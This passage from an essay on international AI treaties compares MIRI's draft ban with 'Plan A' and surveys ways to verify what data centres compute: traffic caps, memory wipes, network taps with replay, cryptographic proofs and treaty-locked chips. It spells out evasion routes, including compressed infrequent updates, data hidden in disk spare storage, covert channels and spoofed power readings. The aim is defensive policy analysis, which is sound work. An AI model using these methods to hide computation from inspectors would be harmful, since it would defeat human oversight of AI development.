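In November 2025, four MIRI researchers set out a very different bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the most general kinds of AI from improving, potentially for decades.

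Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is about a twentieth of AI 2027's figure for GPT-4 and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Companies could keep running older models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and wait for written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these thresholds. The drafters set them low to leave a margin for error, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

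Within 120 days, each country would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The threshold also fits the limits on training, because 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would take years.

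Better algorithms would soon undermine this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen 81-fold, so about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen unregistered chips could perform that much computation in nine days. The draft would therefore ban research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, into training across many scattered sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. To verify compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work. The drafters think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

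Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor research. The United States would also give up its technological lead. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

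| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A common ceiling that rises in steps | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Research on general AI | Open to everyone | Mostly illegal |
| Chips | Joint control of supply | Registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Who decides | Governments bargain case by case | The United States and China, by consensus |
| How it ends | Handover to aligned AIs around 2040 | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

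The draft would give Beijing a large benefit by creating a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members, which would reverse current American export controls. Its summary of costs barely mentions this. China could buy Nvidia's best chips, under monitoring, but Washington would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking machines, so China could not count on learning to make chips as good.

Whether Plan A or MIRI's approach is better depends partly on how long a deal could last. Plan A says a full shutdown is preferable if the agreement is stable and more capable AIs would not help much with alignment, but it calls both conditions doubtful. It predicts that a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so, perhaps leading to an even more dangerous race.

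The two proposals also differ on whether to publish research. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open publication would eventually reveal how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to confine advanced research to people with security clearances and have each country place officials in the other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Plan A's side replied that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but was open to a stricter version if it had enough political support.

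### Would Washington accept a tie?

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger does not settle who comes out ahead. To attract China, Plan A offers it algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. He thinks those are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. There may therefore be no agreement that leaves both sides better off than racing would.

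In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a commentator called Yishan predicts that China might accept equality with America in AI but not a deal that enshrines American superiority. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse Plan A, agrees that it will be hard to find terms both sides can accept. But he notes that many agreements look impossible until a crisis changes the politics, and gives the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020 as examples of policies that had seemed unthinkable months earlier. He adds that the gains from this agreement would be large enough to justify some painful concessions.

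Plan A replies that most Americans would gain from a tie, and that the losers would be the people who expect to control the leading AI. It expects strong opposition from the companies. Kokotajlo adds that a president who wants to become a dictator would find superintelligence very useful and nuclear weapons of little use. This is a good argument that ordinary Americans should want the deal, but it doesn't show that they would get it. As Friedman points out, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' lawsuits and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would still be private by then, since a frightened government might take them over.

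Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American advances, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could hold back for a while with little risk of getting the game's payoff of 0. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the United States would give up its lead before getting anything in return.

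China might also decide that it doesn't need a deal. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about eight months and doubts that it will grow. China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, and as a rising power it may not believe that it must accept very intrusive inspections to avoid defeat. The project replied that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but China would then be the reluctant side. A deal seems most likely when neither government is confident of winning.

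### The naval ratios of 1922

Something similar happened after the First World War, when Britain, the United States and Japan were all building or planning fleets of battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to fix their relative strength. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

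Britain had the strongest navy but agreed to parity with the United States, because it was deeply in debt and the American construction programme could overtake it. Congress had little wish to pay for that programme. Both countries could see that a naval race would be expensive and that they might not like the result.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the United States knew it could push them to accept less. In return for the lower ratio, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters. An AI deal could similarly set unequal limits on compute and give the side with the lower limit a concession elsewhere.

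Scher and colleagues note that the treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap, and that the governments exchanged inventories of the ships they kept. The treaty had no inspectors because battleships are hard to hide. Chips are much easier to hide and are a less reliable measure of strength. A ton of battleship represented roughly the same strength in 1930 as in 1922, while better algorithms could make the same chips many times more useful. The navies also shifted effort to cruisers, whose total tonnage the treaty didn't limit. A deal that capped only compute would give both countries a similar incentive to work on algorithms.

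Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Yishan's prediction about Beijing fits this history. Still, the limits lasted more than a decade, and Plan A needs about eleven years.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Plan A has no equivalent of the 5:5:3 ratio, and its rules change as the technology does. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AIs that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous because nobody can test in advance what such an AI will learn. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

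*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to Plan A because an agreement should leave the parties with less to fight about. Under the plan, each country places its new data centres where the other can force their destruction. The critic doubts that governments would accept this risk without knowing how they would settle disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. It added that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation because everyone could see the research.

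MIRI's draft has a clearer procedure. A council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would decide by consensus, so a limit would stay in place if they disagreed about loosening it. But the same rule applies to surprise inspections of suspected sites and, read literally, would let either country block an inspection on its own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoided this problem with a 15-member council that could order inspections by majority vote. The newer text better reflects who holds power, but it is weaker when one of the two countries is under suspicion, and it relies on each country's intelligence services to compensate.

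### Would China sign in order to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think Beijing wants limits on AI partly because it intends to break them, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey. They also believe that China, being behind, gains whenever the United States slows down. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and develop AI as fast as it can.

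Plan A's designers assume that China will cheat as much as it can, so they disagree with Dodge and Hochberg mainly about whether cheating would work. Detection always brings a response in the game, but the history that Dodge and Hochberg cite shows that it may not in practice. In the 1930s, the victors of the First World War knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it. Dodge and Hochberg also cite the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control, but that record is more mixed than they suggest. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START treaty required Washington and Moscow each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and that inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years.

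The argument about slowing the leader is harder to answer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog also argued that if China signs and runs a secret project, it benefits even if the project fails, because America has lost time. If the delay makes a later race worth 2 to China instead of 1, and the prize is 20, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 89% to 94%. If the later race were worth 3 or more, no inspection could deter cheating.

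However, China would get most of this benefit without cheating, since Plan A lets it catch up openly. The greater danger for the US may be that China complies for several years, learns from the published research and then leaves the deal. The exposed data centres are meant to deter this.

### Keeping the promise at home

Even a sincere promise from Beijing might not be carried out within China. Friedman thinks the Chinese state is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of anything connected with the military. Local officials are also a problem, because their careers have long depended on economic growth. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Local officials might similarly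 protect an AI company that brought jobs and prestige to their province.

The central government eventually sent its own inspectors to the polluted provinces, and enforcement improved. China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. These examples suggest that an AI agreement should depend as little as possible on local regulators, and both proposals would send foreign inspectors directly to data centres. MIRI's research ban would be harder to enforce, because each country would have to find and punish its own offenders, who might need only a few colleagues and ordinary computers to do the banned research.

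That ban would be hard to enforce in the United States too. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question remains open. Plan A avoids this question by requiring publication, but companies ordered to give their most valuable secrets to Chinese competitors would presumably also go to court.

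## Checking what declared data centres are doing

During Plan A's initial pause on training, each government would need to confirm that the other's data centres were doing only inference. Once training resumed under the common ceiling, it would also need to know which models a site ran and whether a training run followed the approved plan. These checks would take place inside buildings that hold model weights, customers' conversations and perhaps military secrets.

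*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of a declared data centre into two parts. Inspectors must check that the operator's account of its work is true and that the work breaks no rules. They must also check that the chips did nothing else, which is harder because an operator can provide accurate records of most of its work and leave out the rest.

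Engineers have proposed four main methods: limits on the flow of data, memory wipes, network taps with replay, and cryptographic proofs. Inspectors could apply all of them to existing chips, without waiting for chips with new built-in functions.

### What missile inspectors could see

American and Soviet negotiators faced a milder conflict between checking and secrecy in the 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched crews destroy them, and could return at short notice for 13 years, up to 20 times a year at first. They also permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans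 therefore measured the canisters that left the plant and X-rayed part of the missile inside. In March 1990, during a dispute about the X-ray machine, the Soviets sent missiles out of the plant unscanned.

Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to broadcast most data from missile test flights without encryption and to exchange the recordings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits new ways of checking missiles with widening the range of deals that were politically possible at the end of the Cold War.

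Inspectors would learn less from site visits about AI than about missiles. A banned missile is illegal wherever they find it, but a chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within a day, and it looks the same doing either. Inspectors can count chips during a visit, but they need a continuous record to know what the chips have done.

The information barrier, which weapons laboratories designed for a future treaty covering individual warheads, is a closer precedent. It is a sealed instrument that measures a warhead's radiation, compares the measurement with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only a green or red light. The radiation shows whether the warhead is genuine, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked on such instruments from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built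 their own prototypes, but no treaty has yet used one.

The hard part is agreeing on who makes the instrument. The host fears that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to hide violations. One remedy is to make several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Another is to keep the electronics simple, because neither government could be sure what all 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 do. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor with a few thousand transistors, partly because its designers could not have planned a backdoor for weapons inspections.

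### Limiting the flow of data between racks

Training a large model uses thousands of chips at once. The chips sit in racks, cabinets that each hold several dozen and can work as a single machine. During ordinary training, each rack works through its own batch of data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and exchanges the result with the other racks so that all copies of the model stay identical. Racks running a model for customers don't need to exchange results this way.

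A rack of chips moves far more data when it trains a model than when it answers questions with one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At each training step, a rack must both send and receive an update of about 1.3 terabytes (trillion bytes). If a step lasts ten seconds, that comes to about 260 gigabytes (billion bytes) a second. A rack of 72 chips that answers questions with the same model needs about 1.4 megabytes (million bytes) a second.

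An agreement could require operators to remove the fast network that links racks for training and to cap traffic on the ordinary network that carries prompts and answers. The cap is necessary because, by a rough estimate, the ordinary network can carry about a terabyte a second per rack, which is fast enough for training.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second per rack, several times what text requires. An update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is 10¹² bytes and would take 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. Training would be impractical if a developer had to wait that long after every ten-second step.

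A cheat would compress the updates and send them less often. The system that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, did both. It exchanged updates once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold from four bytes per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model, the compressed update would be 4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 146, or about 27 gigabytes, and would take about 46 minutes to send under the cap. Thirty steps of ten seconds each take five minutes, so the cheat would spend 46 minutes sending for every five minutes of computation, and training would take roughly ten times as long.

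A tenfold slowdown may not be enough. Plan A's most optimistic estimate is that all but 0.1% of the world's compute could be monitored. If that is right, it would be worth slowing illicit training at declared sites by up to about 1,000-fold, beyond which the unmonitored chips would be the greater danger.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Covenant-72B's developers used only 20 copies of the model, while a frontier data centre would need thousands, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at that scale. Each rack would also have to receive the other racks' updates, which could take longer than sending its own. But methods of training over slow connections keep improving. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals still work if that happens.

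Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's treaty. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text prompts sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Of the permitted uses, image generation needed the most bandwidth, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. Video generation needed less because the chips spent longer computing each clip.

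They then tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method that let the two servers work separately for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The traffic still came in bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, far above the alarm threshold of one megabyte, so the monitor detected it.

The experiment supports the principle, but it used only four chips and small models. The monitor was a program running on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have falsified its reports. A treaty would need a separate device on each cable. The device would count bytes without reading them, so the traffic could stay encrypted and the operator would reveal very little. Inspectors would have to trust the device and be sure that no cable bypassed it.

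Caps between racks do not limit training inside a single rack. A rack of 72 chips as fast as an H100, running at half their maximum speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over five months. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs of that size or larger outright, and caps alone could not enforce that ban. They would suit Plan A's pause better, because a frontier model needs far more computation than one rack can supply.

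Reinforcement learning is another gap. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, so most of the computation is inference. A declared site could generate the attempts, which would look like ordinary answers, and a much smaller secret site could use them to improve the model. To stop this, inspectors would have to know which model had produced the answers, and they can't learn that from a cap on traffic.

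### Wiping the memory

A rack used to train a model in secret has to store the partly trained model. If inspectors could make the operator regularly erase everything in the rack and reload only approved models, the secret training would lose its progress each time.

Inspectors can check that a rack's memory is empty by having the rack fill it with numbers they know, then requesting the numbers at randomly chosen locations. If the rack returns them all promptly, it has no room left for anything else. Inspectors need this test because the rack's software belongs to the operator, so they can't rely on what it reports. Sending enough random numbers to fill a rack's 500 terabytes would take two to three hours over a fast connection. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, therefore describes a system in which the inspectors send a short seed and the rack calculates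 the numbers from it.

An operator could cheat by keeping the seed and recalculating each number when the inspectors ask for it. To prevent this, every number depends on a long chain of earlier ones, and the inspectors allow only a millisecond for a reply. In Amodo Design's tests, a server's main processor could perform about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, while recovering a discarded number would take at least 65,536 steps. The operator also has to wipe every device at the same time, or it could move its secrets from one to the next.

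Amodo Design tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From the results it estimates that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks, which take much longer. The test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, and filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. Scaled up to a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage, that comes to more than 24 hours. This estimate is based on one slow disk, and writing to several disks in parallel might reduce the time considerably.

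It is less clear how much data could survive a wipe. Amodo Design thinks it can keep the data that must remain, such as the operating system, below one gigabyte. But disks also contain spare storage that the computer normally cannot address. One reader of Amodo Design's figures calculated that an operator who reprogrammed the disk controllers could hide about 110 terabytes across a full rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says a wipe would have to erase more than 99.99% of memory and may be impractical. On a rack with 500 terabytes, that would leave less than 50 gigabytes.

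The simplest answer may be to keep disks out of the racks and store approved models on a separate machine that inspectors can check. Wipes every hour or two would then be conceivable, but the operator would still lose a lot of working time.

Wipes could be very effective when combined with a cap on traffic. Between hourly wipes, a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second could send out only 36 gigabytes, slightly more than one compressed update of the Covenant-72B kind. To resume training after a wipe, it would also have to reload its training state. For a model like Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the full state takes up 10–20 terabytes and would take 12 to 23 days to load through the cap. A cheat could start from the approved model each time and load only the changes, but these would grow as training went on.

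### Tapping the network and replaying a sample

Caps and wipes slow training but don't show what the chips did. Inspectors need evidence about the data itself to learn that, and the operator needs a way to provide it without handing over the data.

Most designs rely on hashes. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Someone who holds only the hash cannot work out what the file said, but can later check whether a file is the original. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describe a procedure along these lines:

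1. Glass splitters divert some of the light from each optical fibre that leaves the monitored machines. A simple device, the tap, reads the copied signal, notes the time and calculates hashes of the data.
2. The tap sends the signed hashes to the inspectors. The data stays with the operator, which must keep it or be able to reproduce it.
3. The operator declares what the machines were doing and which traffic belongs to which job.
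4. Some time later, the inspectors pick a few stretches of traffic at random. The operator loads the original data into a sealed computer system on the site, which checks it against the hashes.
5. The system runs the declared program on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs. The inspectors receive only an answer in a format agreed beforehand, such as pass or fail.

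The sealed system is in effect an information barrier for computation, and it raises the same question of who should build it. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build a data centre that both have verified. *A system overview* argues that an advanced chip from a rival country can't be trusted even after inspection. It proposes that each side use processors it trusts, rather than share them, and that the important calculations be repeated on separate machines and the answers compared.

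*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the taps and proposes putting them on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The operator can place its own splitter on the tap's output to see every bit the inspectors receive. When the system needs a random number, the two sides generate it through a coin-flip protocol, in which each commits to a choice before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

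Both governments would still have to rely on guards, cameras and correct wiring. *A system overview* assumes that inspectors can watch everyone who enters the site and install sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals, which could carry data that bypasses the taps. Data can also be hidden within the permitted traffic, for example in the gaps between packets or the address information at the front of each one. Devices called active wardens can smooth out these irregularities, but existing ones are designed to be controlled by one party.

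Taps at the edge of the building capture all the data that enters or leaves, and there are few cables to cover. Taps between racks reveal more about how the chips work together but have to handle far more data. Inside a rack, the connections are mostly copper, which a glass splitter cannot tap. Cankaya thinks that tapping them would require new hardware from the companies that make switches or signal boosters, and that manufacturing could not begin for at least a year.

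### How much to replay

Replaying every computation would take a second data centre, but a small random sample is enough. If inspectors replay a random share p of all computations, they miss any given illicit one with probability 1 − p. They miss all k illicit computations with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Share replayed | Illicit computations before a 63% chance of detection | Before a 95% chance | Before a 99% chance |
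|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Suppose the replay machine has 1% of the site's computing power and runs the operator's programs a tenth as efficiently as the original chips. It can then replay one computation in 1,000. In the game with a prize of 20, inspectors needed an 89% chance of detection to deter cheating. Replaying one in 1,000, they would reach that chance after about 2,250 illicit computations. Training a model on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), in pieces of a million tokens each, takes a million computations. Even if inspectors replayed only one in 100,000, an illicit training run of that size would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping detection.

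These odds are excellent, but they hold only if the taps record the illicit work and the operator cannot predict which parts the inspectors will choose. They also depend on a failed replay being proof of cheating. In practice, a legitimate computation may not repeat exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Software that keeps the order the same is already in commercial use. The American company Thinking Machines reports that it reduces performance by about 5%, and DeepSeek describes the reduction as minimal.

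Some errors would remain. *A system overview* expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would cause false alarms daily. If governments routinely dismissed these alarms, a cheat could pass off a violation as a fault, but treating every alarm as a breach would end the deal within a month. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate alarms, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until they could tell a fault from a violation.

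### Whose computer does the replaying

If the inspectors supply the replay machine, they can see which program it runs. No method can sort every conceivable program into training and inference, but Plan A would avoid this problem by allowing only approved models and approved code for running them. This would also make the reinforcement learning trick harder, because that kind of training works best when the newest version of the model generates the attempts, and that version would not be approved.

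The operator worries that a machine built by a rival government will leak the operator's secrets to that government. Physical isolation might limit such leaks to about a kilobit a second, at an estimated cost of less than 1% of the data centre's price. At that speed, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, or 16 if the thief could compress it 16-fold. But a description of a clever training method might fill only ten kilobytes, which would leak in 80 seconds. Leaked methods would matter less under Plan A, which requires companies to publish them anyway, but customers' conversations would be exposed to leaks under any deal.

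If the operator supplies the machine, the operator's secrets are safer, but the inspectors can no longer see the program. Reuter and co-authors proposed a way round this in 2026. The operator would divide its work into compartments and show that each started from a frozen copy of the model and used only a limited amount of new data and computation to produce its output. Answering a million-token prompt requires only about two megabytes of new data, while training on a trillion tokens requires about a million times as much, and far more computation.

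A cheat could cut the training into steps small enough to fit the limits, but each step would have to start from the state the last one left. At 10–20 terabytes, that state is millions of times larger than the permitted input. The idea is promising because it relies on a large physical difference that would be hard to disguise. It may not block every kind of training, especially methods that change only a small part of a model. The inspectors would also need another way to confirm that the frozen model was an approved one.

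### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An operator could prove that an answer came from an approved model, identified by its hash, without revealing the model's weights. Inspectors could check the proof on their own computers, and neither side would have to trust a machine the other built.

Warhead experts have explored the same principle. In 2014 Glaser, the physicist Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed sending neutrons through a warhead into detectors that the host had preloaded with the complement of the expected pattern. A genuine warhead would fill in the rest, so every detector would show the same reading and reveal nothing about the design, whereas a fake would make some readings differ.

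Researchers usually conclude that this method of proof is impractical for AI because it takes too much computation. In a recent experiment with very small models, proving that a given model had produced one token took more than a million times as long as producing the token.

Sampling might make such proofs practical. If an operator set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it could prove about one token in a billion, and the inspectors would choose which. As the table shows, a cheat could then expect to produce roughly a billion false tokens before being caught. A billion tokens of text is only a few gigabytes, but a model also produces internal results with each token, and a cheat could replace these with about 30 kilobytes of hidden data for each token. A billion false tokens could carry about 30 terabytes, enough for some 30 uncompressed updates to a trillion-parameter model or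 more than 1,000 compressed ones. Proofs at this rate would have to be combined with caps on traffic.

Specialists also disagree about whether this calculation is right. Some think each proof would also have to cover all the preceding text. For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, this would multiply the computation needed by another 10,000 and cut the sample to one token in ten trillion. Others think the operator could avoid this by publishing hashes of the intermediate results as it went. Bugs in the proof software are a more familiar risk, because programmers have repeatedly left gaps in such systems that let people prove false statements.

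### Dates and costs

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that the technology for checking declared sites could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. If work on that scale began now, the checks would be ready by the end of 2028 on the first estimate, before the deal in Plan A's scenario, and at the end of 2031 on the second.

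The two estimates probably differ because they describe different systems. Plan A needs a system good enough to police a pause, and it can improve the equipment during the pause. Harack and colleagues want a system that would still work if algorithms improved quickly, training spread across many small sites and the rules covered secret military uses. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges each method separately and concludes that governments could securely remove the fast networks or cap their traffic with a year's notice. They could probably also set up replay, although hidden channels might still carry more than 1% of the traffic.

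Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations on its own. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until research has advanced substantially, and their summary gives no date for that. The human layers need much less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If leaders wanted a deal next year, they would have to rely heavily on people, crude caps on network traffic, and the removal of cables.

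Money is a smaller problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a site would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and taps on its internal network about 0.2–1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million at the edge and about $20–150 million inside. These estimates cover equipment more fully than disruption, and a day without a rack while its disks are wiped could cost the operator more than the tap.

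### The pilots

Engineers have begun to test whole systems on a small scale. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the firm is building, which combines network taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips. The firm also graded the field's progress and found that the basic algorithms had advanced well, but that the security of replay machines, the correct installation of taps, and physical security and audits were behind schedule. Nobody had started attacking replay systems to find their weaknesses.

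Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an attempt to fill part of that gap. The start-up is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. It relies partly on the chips' own security functions. Over 18 months, the institute's experts will try to defeat it by faking its power readings, routing data through hidden channels and physically tampering with the machines. Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

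Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%. Even if it succeeds, an operator might be able to hide a tenth of its work inside that margin. Power readings are also easy to manipulate. In one demonstration, Anthropic's Fable model wrote a program that trained a small neural network while the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Every calculation was a real part of the training, and the program controlled the power by changing the size of each piece of work. Power meters may help catch large discrepancies, but they are poor evidence of what a chip is computing.

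Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are far fewer than the hundred thousand in a large data centre, and Lucid considers the hardest parts of scaling up to be the number of devices and making sure that each is properly installed. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would run hardware testbeds, set up prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre.

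Beijing would be reluctant to accept a system that only Americans and Europeans had tested. Amodo Design suggests following the model of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American scientists used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they had not ratified it, largely because Washington doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. They ratified it in 1990, after agreeing on new inspection rules. An equivalent for AI could start with one small data centre in each country that held nothing secret. The other side's engineers would install their taps there, and the hosts would try to evade them.

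## Chips that enforce a treaty

Taps, traffic caps and memory wipes would let inspectors monitor chips that already exist. AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, instead builds the treaty into new chips in its slowdown ending. The two countries' AIs negotiate the deal in July 2028, and in August factories switch to "tamper-evident chips that can only run treaty-compliant AIs". The countries replace their old chips in step, so that neither gains by backing out halfway, and both can start with the most important ones. The swap is supposed to take several months, and by October the new chips are "a significant minority" of the total.

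The two countries can enforce a peace treaty without finding every old chip. Once a supermajority of the chips on each side run AIs that must uphold the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. A supermajority is enough for a peace treaty between countries whose armies and factories depend on AI, but a limit on training would need a stricter standard, because a small share of the world's chips could train a forbidden model.

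A treaty-locked chip is built to run only permitted work, or to reveal tampering and forbidden use. No company is known to sell one, but many of the parts exist separately in phones, games consoles, bank equipment and Nvidia's products.

### What the chip would have to do

The chip must first be able to prove which chip it is. The factory can store a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the H100.

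The chip must also attest to the software it is running. As it starts up, it calculates a hash of each program it loads, signs the result and sends it to the inspectors, who compare it with a list of approved programs. Recent Nvidia chips can do part of this through a feature called confidential computing. However, these chips attest mainly to their own low-level software, and an AI model is data that other programs load later. A treaty-locked chip would have to extend the check to those programs and the model.

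The chip must then refuse work that the treaty forbids. Games consoles already refuse software without the manufacturer's signature, and their history is discouraging. In 2018 hobbyists published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia chip. The flaw let owners run any software, and Nintendo could not repair the millions of consoles already sold. In 2021 Nvidia released a graphics card that detected cryptocurrency mining and ran it at half speed. Within weeks the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and in 2022 a mining firm released software that defeated it on later cards.

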